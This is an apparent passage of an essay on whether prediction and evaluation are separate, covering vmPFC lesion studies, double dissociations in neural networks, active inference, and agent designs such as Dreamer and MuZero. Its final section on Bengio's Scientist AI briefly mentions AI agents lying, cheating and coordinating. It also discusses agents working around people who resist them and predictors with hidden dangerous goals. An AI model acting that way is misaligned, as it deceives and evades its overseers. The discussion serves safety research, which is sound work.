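| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference from the other groups |
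| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Always refused |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | More willing than both other groups in every scenario |

In the high-conflict dilemmas, the vmPFC patients' odds of answering yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. If 20 per cent of healthy people said yes, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54 per cent of the patients did.

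Philosophers call such answers *utilitarian*, because they favour whatever produces the most welfare overall. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and for saving them. The patients answered normally when only one rule applied. When the two conflicted, horror at the act held most people back, but the patients felt less of it.

Philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected in *Do Abnormal Responses Show Utilitarian Bias?* that many of the scenarios don't set the greater good against a duty. *Koenigs et al. reply* (2008) sorted the scenarios as Kahane and Shackel had proposed and found the same increase. Six patients is a very small sample, but Messimeris and colleagues consider the effect well established. They add that later work also found it in impersonal dilemmas, so it may not depend on direct physical harm.

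The wording of the question is a bigger difficulty for the debate about internalism. People can say that they would push a man off a bridge and still think it wrong. If the patients were doing that, their moral judgments could be normal but hold them back less than before, which is close to what Roskies needs. Researchers could find out by asking patients both whether they would do something and whether it is wrong. Even then they would learn only what patients expect to do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that answers to moral dilemmas have no consequences, whereas players in the ultimatum game really gain or lose money.

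### The poisoner who used sugar by mistake

In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked directly about right and wrong. Nine people with damage to both sides of the vmPFC, seven with other brain damage and eight healthy people read stories about everyday events and rated a person's action in each from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). In some stories, the person tried to cause harm and failed, for example by putting sugar in a friend's coffee believing it was poison. In others, the person caused harm by accident, caused it on purpose, or did nothing harmful.

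The vmPFC patients rated failed attempts to harm someone as much more permissible than the other groups did, but their ratings of the other three kinds of story were normal. All nine patients judged a failed attempt less harshly than an accident that did harm, while the other groups tended to do the opposite.

Young and colleagues think that the patients lacked the emotional reaction that an intention to kill normally provokes, although the study didn't measure emotion during the task. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* suggests instead that such patients can't take account of things they can't perceive, such as intentions. But the patients hadn't missed the intentions completely, since they rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts. They seem to have known that the person meant to kill but given that intention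 too little weight.

Cameron, Reber and colleagues (2018), in *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments*, found that both spontaneous and deliberate moral judgments were weaker in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with hippocampal damage approved of sacrificing one person in moral dilemmas less often than healthy people did and had stronger skin responses. Patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, usually approve more often and have weaker skin responses during such dilemmas.

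These results weaken the premise that the patients' moral judgments are intact. Roskies's argument requires people who judge as others do but aren't moved. In the cases where emotion seems to matter most, the patients judge differently. An internalist would expect someone who feels little about an attempted murder to condemn it less. The earlier evidence of normal judgment came largely from tests like the one given to EVR, which scored his reasons and could miss a change in his verdicts.

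Her argument could still succeed for acts that the patients condemn as firmly as other people do. They all refused to abandon the baby, for instance, and there is no evidence that they would be willing to do it in real life. A fairer test would offer patients a small, real temptation, such as a chance to keep someone else's money. Researchers would ask at that moment whether keeping it was wrong, and check whether the patients who said yes kept it less often than those who said no.

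### Belief and desire

The dispute matters to philosophers partly because of an older puzzle. A moral judgment seems to be a belief, and it seems to motivate people by itself. But on a view that goes back to David Hume, a belief can't move anyone to act without a separate desire. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, discusses ways to reconcile these claims, such as making an exception for moral beliefs or saying that they motivate only when other things are equal.

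If Roskies is right that moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, there is an easier solution. Moral beliefs can belong to the world model along with ordinary factual beliefs, and the desire to act on them comes from elsewhere. An internalist can answer that a moral judgment is partly a desire. On that view, a patient who calls an act wrong but feels no pull to avoid it has kept only the factual part of the judgment.

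One well-tested patient who sincerely judged an act wrong and had no motivation to avoid it would show that some evaluative judgments fail to motivate. Researchers would still not know how the brain produces judgment and motivation. The injury might have cut a connection between two working systems, as Roskies proposes, or damaged the system that gives outcomes their value. Or a single system might produce both, and the injury might have left its signal strong enough for the patient to say the act is wrong but too weak for the patient to act on that judgment.

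If the internalists were right, that would not settle how the brain is organised either. They would deny that the patient's verdict is a moral judgment, but the patient could still know that the act would hurt someone and break a rule, and not care.

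## Do these dissociations show that evaluation is a separate part of the mind?

Many of the patients described so far kept much of their knowledge but lost some ability to use it in choosing or acting. A double dissociation also requires people who have lost the knowledge but still react to good and bad events. The comparison is fairest when both kinds of patient face the same events.

### Learning the fact and learning the reaction

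Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, made this comparison with three people. The researchers paired some sights and sounds with a stimulus that makes the body react without any learning, as a sudden loud noise does. After enough pairings, a healthy person's body reacts to the sight or sound alone, which psychologists call *conditioning*. Healthy people can usually also say which sights and sounds came with the stimulus.

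| Damage on both sides of the brain | Learned the bodily reaction | Learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala only | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus only | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

Neither task can simply have been the harder one, because the first two patients each learned what the other could not.

This study is the strongest human evidence that knowing about an event and reacting to it are separable, but it is less direct evidence about evaluation. Participants didn't have to choose anything, and the card game showed that a bodily reaction can indicate that something matters without indicating whether it is good or bad. The study also tested new learning, and amygdala damage in adulthood might stop someone from acquiring new reactions without removing those they acquired in childhood.

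### Feelings that outlast the memory

People with hippocampal damage can also keep a feeling after they have forgotten its cause, as Feinstein, Duff and Tranel found in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (2010). Five patients and five healthy people watched film clips, some about loss and death and some funny. After 5 to 10 minutes, the healthy group remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that healthy people recalled about 30 details and one patient recalled none.

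Yet all five patients still felt the emotion half an hour later. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and afterwards couldn't remember anything about them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour. Discover describes a later study in which people with Alzheimer's disease showed the same pattern. Four of them remembered nothing about the sad films, but all four were still sad after the memory test, and three were sad half an hour after the films.

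Sadness lasted longer in the amnesic patients than in healthy people. Feinstein and colleagues suggested that the patients couldn't come to terms with a feeling they couldn't explain. Merel Kindt, a psychologist who studies fear, told National Geographic that the researchers could easily have tested this by giving the patients a reason for their sadness.

These patients understood the films while they were watching, so their knowledge produced the feeling in the usual way. The study shows only that the feeling could continue without the memory. A lingering mood also differs from evaluation because it isn't attached to any option, so a woman who is sad without knowing why has no more reason to avoid one film than another.

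Kindt's own work comes closer to the opposite case, in which people make a prediction without the usual feeling. Volunteers learned to fear pictures of spiders because the pictures came with electric shocks. Those who then received the drug propranolol still expected a shock when they saw the pictures but no longer feared them. They had healthy brains, so no other impairment could explain the difference. But Kindt measured fear, not choice, so the volunteers might still have paid to avoid the shock.

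### What losing either part would look like

A small model shows the effect of completely separating prediction from evaluation. A person has to choose between options A and B, each of which leads to either outcome *x* or outcome *y*. The probability of *x* is 0.9 with A and 0.2 with B. The person gives *x* a weight of 10 and *y* a weight of 0.

value of A = (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

value of B = (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0) = 2

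An injury could set both weights to zero, or it could destroy the predictions, so that *x* and *y* seem equally likely whatever the person does.

| | Value of A | Value of B | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 9 | 2 | Choose A, and explain why |
| Weights set to zero | 0 | 0 | Say that A will probably lead to *x*, without preferring A |
| Predictions destroyed | 5 | 5 | Take *x* over *y* if someone offers both, without knowing how to get *x* |

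Either injury leaves the person with no basis for choosing between A and B, so an examiner can't tell from the choice alone which injury they have. The examiner would need to ask what each option leads to and, as a separate test, offer *x* and *y* directly.

No group of patients fits the middle case exactly. People with vmPFC damage choose between chocolate bars fairly consistently, which they couldn't do if their weights were zero. A partial loss is more realistic. The apathetic patients with CADASIL, for example, still gave rewards some weight, but less than usual.

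Amnesia is close to the last case, because people who can't form new memories can't learn what a new option leads to. However, past experience can sometimes still guide them. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes an old experiment in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède shook an amnesic patient's hand with a pin hidden between his fingers. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick. She may have learned a low value for the handshake itself, as the habit system does, and so didn't need to predict a pinprick. The model leaves out this kind of stored value, which can guide a choice even after the person has forgotten the facts behind it.

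### Can one system produce a double dissociation?

A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. A double dissociation usually rules this out, but a single system can sometimes produce one. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 90 per cent at describing consequences and 70 per cent at choosing, while a severely injured patient scores 20 and 50 per cent. The first patient is better at describing than choosing and the second is better at choosing than describing, but the first scores higher than the second on both tests. Damage to a single system could produce these scores if describing holds up under mild damage and collapses under severe damage, while choosing declines gradually.

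Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, each patient must do better than the other on one of the tests. Bullinaria gives a case from reading that meets this standard:

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

The patient with damage to only the amygdala and the patient with damage to only the hippocampus also meet it. On the traditional view, the brain would then need one part for reading abstract words and another for concrete words, and one part for learning facts and another for learning reactions.

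Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, tested that inference on an artificial neural network that had learned to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Letters activated features of a word's meaning through an intermediate layer, and a group of "clean-up" units then corrected small errors in the result. No part of the network was assigned to abstract words or to concrete ones.

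Cutting connections between the letters and the intermediate layer mostly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words. This happened because concrete words had more meaning features, which the clean-up units could use to compensate for a poor signal from the letters. Abstract words had fewer features, so they depended more on a good signal.

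Every word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. A researcher who saw only the reading scores might have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Similarly, patients might differ in what they can do because their remaining abilities rely on one network in different ways, even if no part of it is devoted to evaluation.

Some of the variation was also due to chance. Plaut found that lesions of the same size could have different effects, and warned against relying on single patients. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment using a simpler network with only letter and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, copied each one ten times and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random, giving 100 simulated patients at each level of damage.

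Cutting connections from letters to meanings left most of the simulated patients worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the opposite pattern. Two patients with opposite problems could therefore have the same kind of damage, in the same place and to the same extent. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a similar result from another network, where the apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve. If researchers test many patients and publish the most striking cases, they will tend to report some from both ends.

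That is a reason for caution about the 1995 study, which had one patient for each pattern. But chance is a less likely explanation for its results, because the patients' damage was in different places and the patient with damage in both places failed at both kinds of learning.

The networks also partly support specialisation. When Malharin and colleagues cut the connections among the meaning units, nearly all the simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Nobody had assigned those connections to concrete words, but during training they had become more important for those words. Evaluation could be partly specialised in the same way, with some regions contributing more to it than others.

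Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result is sound but that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two places Plaut damaged did make different contributions. In Bullinaria's own simulations, apparent double dissociations in small networks usually turned into single ones when the network was larger. Individual units in a small network may matter so much that they act like modules, and avoiding this can take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly needs. However, damage throughout one large network could still produce a strong double dissociation between rare words that follow a rule and common words that break it, because frequent practice and regularity protect words in different ways.

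The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that, in general, double dissociations can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. For evaluation, that evidence includes the location of the damage, the effects of drugs and the responses of healthy people.

### Do the undamaged parts work as they did before?

When an injury removes one part of a system, researchers usually assume that the other parts still work normally and produce the patient's remaining abilities. Martha Farah called this the *locality assumption* in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994). She argued that it is probably wrong in general, because regions of the brain constantly influence one another.

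One of her examples is people who can no longer consciously recognise faces but still show signs of recognition on indirect tests. The locality assumption makes it natural to infer that conscious recognition is a separate component, which the injury has removed. Without that assumption, the injury may instead have damaged the face-recognition system itself, leaving it too weak to produce a name but strong enough to influence an indirect test. A patient who calls an act wrong but feels little pull to avoid it could likewise have a damaged system rather than a missing component.

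Laplane's patients, whose prefrontal cortex was underactive, show why the assumption matters. If such a patient never thinks about the future, the problem could be in the damaged tissue or in distant regions that no longer receive their usual input.

Plaut disagreed with Farah about what follows from networks like his own, and titled his commentary *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). Even if he is right, damage to one region can change the information another region receives. For example, someone whose evaluation is impaired may stop exploring, and so learn less about the world even though their ability to learn is intact.

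### Preferences as predictions

*Active inference* is a theory of the brain that has no separate quantity called value. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. A hungry person in some sense predicts that they will be fed, finds that they aren't, and gets up to make a sandwich. The theory treats goals as predictions that the brain holds firmly enough to act on.

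The example with A and B can be rewritten in these terms. Weights of 10 and 0 become a belief that *x* is what normally happens to someone like me, with a probability of about 0.99995, against 0.00005 for *y*. The general rule is:

preferred probability of an outcome = e^(its weight) ÷ sum of e^(weight) over all outcomes

An option then scores well if it is likely to bring about what the person "expects". The score is the average natural logarithm of these preferred probabilities, which is almost 0 for *x* and about −10 for *y*:

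score of A = (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × −10) = −1

score of B = (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × −10) = −8

A is ahead by 7, exactly as it was when the values were 9 and 2. Setting the weights to zero corresponds to a preferred probability of 0.5 for each outcome, and the options tie again. (The full theory also gives credit to actions that reduce uncertainty, which this example leaves out.)

The rewritten version, which calls preferences predictions, still needs two sets of numbers, one for what each option will probably lead to and one for what the person "expects" to happen to them. An injury could still damage one set and spare the other. The dissociation would remain, but the patient would be described as having lost a particular kind of belief instead of a value.

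### Apathy as a weak prediction

Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe (2020), in *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, made the stronger, testable claim that apathy results from overly imprecise predictions about one's own actions. *Precision* is the inverse of a prediction's variance, so a precise prediction allows for only a narrow range of outcomes. In their account, a person with a precise prediction of success acts to make it true, while a person with a vague one accepts things as they are and revises the prediction. This could explain why some patients don't start anything even when nobody has asked them to weigh up a reward.

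Forty-seven healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each pressed a sensor to send a ball across a screen towards a target, using about 35 or 65 per cent of their maximum force. In some blocks, accurate shots earned money. In 320 of the 1,080 rounds, the ball disappeared soon after it started moving, and the person had to estimate where it would have stopped.

People tended to think they had done better than they had. The researchers explained this with a formula that mixes what a person expected with what their senses told them:

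estimate = *w* × target position + (1 − *w*) × true position

*w* = variance of the sensory evidence ÷ (variance of the sensory evidence + variance of the prediction)

*w* is larger when the prediction is more precise, meaning its variance is smaller. It averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 across individuals. If the ball stopped 100 pixels short of the target, a typical person would place it only 30 pixels short.

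People who scored as more apathetic on the part of the questionnaire about starting and carrying out activities had less precise predictions, as the account requires. The correlation was a modest 0.37, so it accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation between people, after the researchers allowed for how consistently each person hit the target. There was no significant link between the precision of predictions and overall apathy, emotional sensitivity or social motivation.

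The direction of causation is also unclear. Vague predictions might make people apathetic, but people who care less about hitting a target may also be less inclined to imagine hitting it. In that case, a difference in evaluation would have produced the difference in prediction.

The theory treats a rewarding outcome as a prediction that the brain holds with high precision, so paying people should make their predictions more precise. Instead, it made them slightly less precise relative to how variable their shots were. Hezemans and colleagues suggest that people who can win money attend more to their errors so that they can improve. That is sensible, but it means the theory can explain a change in either direction.

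*Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson's disease* (Hezemans, Wolpe and colleagues, 2022) reports the same link with apathy in older people. Among 17 people with Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people, those with more apathy relied less on their predictions, though the patients as a group relied on them about as much as the healthy people. The researchers also gave the patients atomoxetine, which increases the effect of the brain chemical noradrenaline. The drug made no difference on average, but it strengthened predictions more in patients who had lost more of the brainstem cells that produce noradrenaline.

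None of these participants had abulia or an auto-activation deficit. Weak predictions may help explain ordinary differences in drive but not why someone lies on a beach until she burns.

### A module, a partnership or one process?

The evidence so far allows three readings. Evaluation may be a separate module that an injury can remove without affecting prediction. Evaluation and prediction may be partly separable processes that shape each other. Or they may be one process that researchers describe in two ways.

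Evaluation could in principle be a strictly separate module, since engineers can build artificial agents with a separate part for value. The study of conditioning and facts fits this view well, and so do patients who can say which card decks are bad but keep choosing from them. Evidence that damage to emotion also changes what people know fits it less well.

Healthy people tend to remember the gist of an emotional event especially well, compared with its details. Adolphs, Tranel and Buchanan (2005) found that 16 people with damage on one side of the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, did not show this pattern. *Emotional Autobiographical Memories in Amnesic Patients with Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that eight people with hippocampal damage recalled emotional events from their lives much as other people did. Two people whose damage also included the amygdala and nearby cortex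 recalled a lower proportion of unpleasant events.

Memories like these supply the probabilities people use to make decisions. Suppose four out of ten of someone's business deals of a certain kind have gone badly. If they remember all six good deals but only two of the bad ones, they will put the risk at two in eight, or 25 per cent, when it is really 40 per cent. Their next bad deal will look like a failure of prediction, even though it began with a weak reaction to losses. The two people injured in infancy may be extreme cases of this.

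This favours the partnership, which also fits the vmPFC evidence. One region could contribute to both processes, as the vmPFC would if the cognitive-map theory were partly right. But the memory studies are small, and the amygdala might have a direct role in storing memories, independent of evaluation.

The single-process reading is harder to assess. If it only translates weights into preferred probabilities, it predicts the same choices as the account that uses weights, so no experiment on choice can distinguish the two. The stronger version makes different predictions, because it holds that the precision of one prediction controls both how people see the results of their actions and whether they act.

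| Test | Separate module | Partly separable processes | One precision for perception and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask patients with impaired evaluation to predict outcomes they learned about before the injury | Normal | Mostly normal | Abnormal, if they concern the patient's own actions |
| Ask them about outcomes they have met since the injury | Normal, given the same experience | Worse where emotion usually helps people to learn | Abnormal, if they concern the patient's own actions |
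| Restore a patient's drive with a drug | Predictions stay the same | Predictions change gradually, as the patient learns from acting | Estimates of their own performance change at once |

KD would have been a good candidate for the drug test. Researchers could have given him the ball task before levodopa, an hour after his first dose, and again during the weeks when he was off medication. If his reward sensitivity returned within the hour but his estimates of where the ball stopped did not change, a single precision could not easily explain both results.

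The other two readings are harder to tell apart because they differ mainly in what happens over time. Researchers would have to follow people from soon after an injury and give them the same new experiences as a comparison group, including some unpleasant ones. They would test what each person predicted, how much they liked the outcomes they received, and what they chose. If patients chose badly from the start but still made accurate predictions about new situations years later, that would support a separate module. If their predictions were accurate at first and then grew worse, mainly about losses and other people's reactions, the injury to evaluation would have gradually damaged their model of the world.

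## Are prediction and evaluation separate parts in artificial agents?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, used a case of brain damage to explain what artificial agents might lack. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

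Sutskever didn't name the man, but his description sounds like EVR, though some details differ. EVR had a tumour, and the published accounts of his delays are mostly about restaurants and office papers. But he needed two hours to get ready for work, which may be the source of the detail about socks. His feelings were severely blunted but may not have gone completely, since he could still smile at his own indecision.

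*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the loss of emotion in the story may have been incomplete and that the injury may also have damaged thinking. Both doubts apply to EVR, whose injury stopped a large part of his right frontal cortex from working. The commentary also rejected Sutskever's view that emotions are relatively simple, because most people would struggle to explain how envy differs from jealousy. That shows that emotions are hard to define, but the part of them that guides choice could still be simple.

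### Emotions and the value function

Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the brain, where they adjust a person's *value function*. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, a value function estimates how much reward to expect from a given state onward. It allows the system to learn before the final result is in. Sutskever's example was a chess player who loses a piece and doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

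prediction error = reward received + value of the new state − value of the old state

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the player's chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the player can learn from it straight away. Dopamine cells seem to signal a similar error.

This explains less about EVR than it seems to. Sutskever said that a value function makes learning more efficient, and that an agent could do the same things more slowly without one, but EVR's trouble was with choosing. Many artificial agents use a value function only during training. Afterwards, a separate *policy* picks an action in each state, so deleting the value function wouldn't change their behaviour. The comparison with EVR works better for agents that use their value function whenever they choose, as many chess programs do.

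Patel asked whether language models might learn a value function from pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Sutskever thought they could, but said it was "not 100% obvious".

### What happens when only the reward changes

Engineers can build agents in which prediction and evaluation are separate from the start. A common design has four learned parts.

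| Part | What it learns | If only the reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Which state follows each action | Stays the same |
| Reward predictor | How much reward each state brings | Has to learn the new rewards |
| Value function | How much reward to expect from each state onward | Has to change |
| Policy | Which action to take in each state | Has to change, if the best action is now different |

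Suppose a robot in a hall can turn left and reach the kitchen in one step, or turn right into a corridor and reach a workshop one step later. It earns 10 for reaching the kitchen and nothing for reaching the workshop, and each step after the first cuts a reward by 10 per cent. Turning left is therefore worth 10 and turning right is worth 0. If the owner moves the reward to the workshop, turning left is worth 0 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The transition model needs no correction, because each turn still leads to the same place.

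The robot may still turn left. If it follows a policy learned under the old rewards, it will keep heading for the kitchen until someone retrains that policy, even if its reward predictor now assigns the kitchen a value of zero. The vmPFC patients who rated a food lower but kept pressing the button for it behaved similarly. A robot that recalculated the value of each action before moving would change course at once. Separating prediction from evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's choices will follow its current values.

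Ramanan Sekar and colleagues tested a change of reward with simulated robots in 2020. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explored without any task reward and learned a world model from camera images. The researchers then supplied a reward for a task, and the agent learned a policy by practising inside its model. It did almost as well as an agent that had received the task's rewards from the start. However, Plan2Explore was already evaluating states by how much it could learn from them while it explored, because it sought out situations in which its predictions disagreed with one another.

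Plan2Explore uses the design of Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed. Dreamer's world model learns to compress what the agent sees, predict the next compressed state and predict the reward. A value function and a policy then learn from sequences that the world model generates. Prediction and evaluation aren't completely separate, because errors in predicting reward are also used to adjust the world model. To test how much this mattered in the third version, the researchers blocked different errors from shaping its internal states. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct images, and less on learning to predict reward.

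In September 2025, Hafner and colleagues released Dreamer 4. They first trained its world model on recordings of the video game Minecraft, without rewards. They then added rewards and trained the policy inside that model. The agent occasionally collected diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, even though it had never practised in the game itself.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a stricter separation in 2022, in which an agent would have a world model and a separate cost module. One part of the cost module is fixed and supplies basic drives, comparable to pain and hunger. Another part learns to predict the fixed part's future output. The agent plans by searching for actions whose predicted results have a low cost.

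Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, implements part of this design. Its world model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Researchers set a robot arm a task by giving the system a picture of the result they want, and the system scores each plan by the distance between its predicted result and that picture. A new picture changes the goal without changing the world model. The system has no built-in drives and doesn't learn to predict future scores, so it tests only part of LeCun's proposal. LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the approach at a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in 2026.

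### When evaluation shapes the world model

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, has the opposite design. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without receiving their rules. It plans with an internal model, but that model never has to predict the next board position or the next picture. It learns from three errors:

training error = error in reward + error in value + error in policy

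The policy error measures how far the agent's first guess about a move differs from the move it prefers after searching ahead. Evaluation therefore determines what the model of the world contains. If the robot's rewards never depend on whether the workshop light is on, this kind of training does not require its model to represent the light. If the owner later started rewarding the robot for switching the light off, a Dreamer-type agent would probably represent the light already, because it had learned to reconstruct camera images, while a MuZero-type agent might have to learn about it first.

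Jinke He and colleagues found in 2023 that MuZero's model was also tied to the agent's usual behaviour. It predicted the value of unfamiliar policies poorly, which limited how much the agent could improve by planning. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, was also trained to predict its own encoding of the next image. Partly because of this, it could learn Atari games from about two hours of play. An agent that learns from evaluation alone seems to miss much of what it could learn from each observation.

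An engineer could delete MuZero's reward and value predictors after training, but they would already have shaped the remaining model, which would lack information about things that never affected the score. The two people with frontal injuries from infancy may have had similar but milder gaps in their knowledge, if weak reactions to punishment kept them from learning social rules.

A language model trained only to predict text has no reward signal. For each word, training penalises the model by −ln(P), where P is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Words given the same probability get the same penalty, whether the sentence reports a rescue or a massacre.

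*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies such a model as not goal-directed, and says that it usually acquires goals in later training, for example from reinforcement learning on people's ratings. But a user can get goal-directed behaviour even from the original model by writing a goal into the prompt, since the model will continue as a person with that goal might. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) adds that people wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, and that the patterns a model imitates carry those goals. Researchers have also found value-like signals inside trained models, so the lack of a reward in pretraining doesn't prove that a model has no evaluation.

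### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build *Scientist AI*, a system with an excellent world model and no preferences. One part would propose theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. In their view, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few ways to act and no goals.

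The designers would label most training text with its source to keep human goals out of the system. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example in *The Scientist AI* of an internet flooded with the statement that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. If every copy instead reads "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", the system learns about the people who say so and has to infer the Earth's shape from all the evidence. Similarly, the system would treat a written threat as a fact about its author.

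The designers would also keep the effects of the system's answers out of its training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this *consequence-invariant* training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. It can still predict consequences, including those of its own forecasts.

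When a forecast can affect the event it predicts, accuracy may not be enough to determine which forecast to give. Suppose a bank will probably fail if the system puts its chance of failure at 90 per cent, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money, but will probably survive if the system puts it at 5 per cent. Either forecast could be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking what would happen after each possible forecast, then choosing a forecast by a rule that ignores which outcome is better. They admit that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to ordinary program code around the predictor, using criteria that people can inspect.

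The same code could use the predictor to check other agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm with and without the patch, and the code would block it if the difference in log-odds exceeded a limit. If the patch raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the difference would be:

ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) = 2.3

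With a limit of 1, the code would block the patch. People would have to set the limit and decide what counts as harm, so the design still includes evaluation but moves it out of the network to where people can see it.

### How easily could it become an agent?

Adding goals to a good predictor takes very little work. In the earlier example with options A and B, a few lines of code could weight the outcomes by 10 and 0 and pick the option with the higher total. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges the danger that someone could keep asking the system what an agent would do to reach a goal, and then carry out the answers.

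Bengio now plans to build an agent deliberately. He told Wiblin in an April 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The formal argument he and his colleagues published that summer covers only the predictor, and they say the safety of agents built on it is a separate question.

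Raymond D, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, thinks the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A network that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player when someone plays the moves it grades highest. Another commenter replied that agents are worrying because their outputs depend on what will bring about a result, so an agent will change its output to get around people who plan to resist, whereas a pure predictor's answer depends on what is true. This reply works for most questions of fact, but "which move is best?" already contains a goal, so an accurate answer serves that goal.

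*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. The essay also argues that a system can't discover causes without acting, because two things can occur together without either causing the other. Scientist AI could learn from experiments that people have already done, which partly answers this objection, but it would have no drive to run new ones. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all the existing data equally well, it will average over them without trying to decide between them. Plan2Explore, by contrast, sought out the observations that would settle such disagreements. A predictor without preferences may be safer because it lacks this drive, but it needs someone else to decide what is worth finding out.

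### Could goals appear by themselves?

Raymond D also suspects that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever the system's world model fails to match reality. Bengio and colleagues accept that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, but they argue that this is very unlikely. To help bring about a difficult, harmful outcome, the predictor would usually have to underestimate danger on many separate questions, in ways that fitted together. They prove, under certain assumptions, that:

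chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They define *R* by grouping randomly initialised predictors according to performance on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing.

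Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because the training contains no direct signal about consequences, but they have not measured either quantity in a real system. They also concede that a network could have beliefs it can't put into words, which would make a hidden goal harder to detect. Their argument doesn't cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes.

The project is still at an early stage. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio leads the work, announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. Wiblin reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million, that a full-sized model would cost billions, and that critics worry the system will arrive too late to matter.

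Researchers could test on a smaller scale whether keeping consequences out of training keeps preferences out of a predictor. They could train two predictors on the same data, but give only one of them feedback on what happened after people used its forecasts. They would then ask both about cases like the bank's, where more than one forecast could come true. The claim would be supported if only the predictor with feedback favoured forecasts that led to outcomes its training had rewarded.

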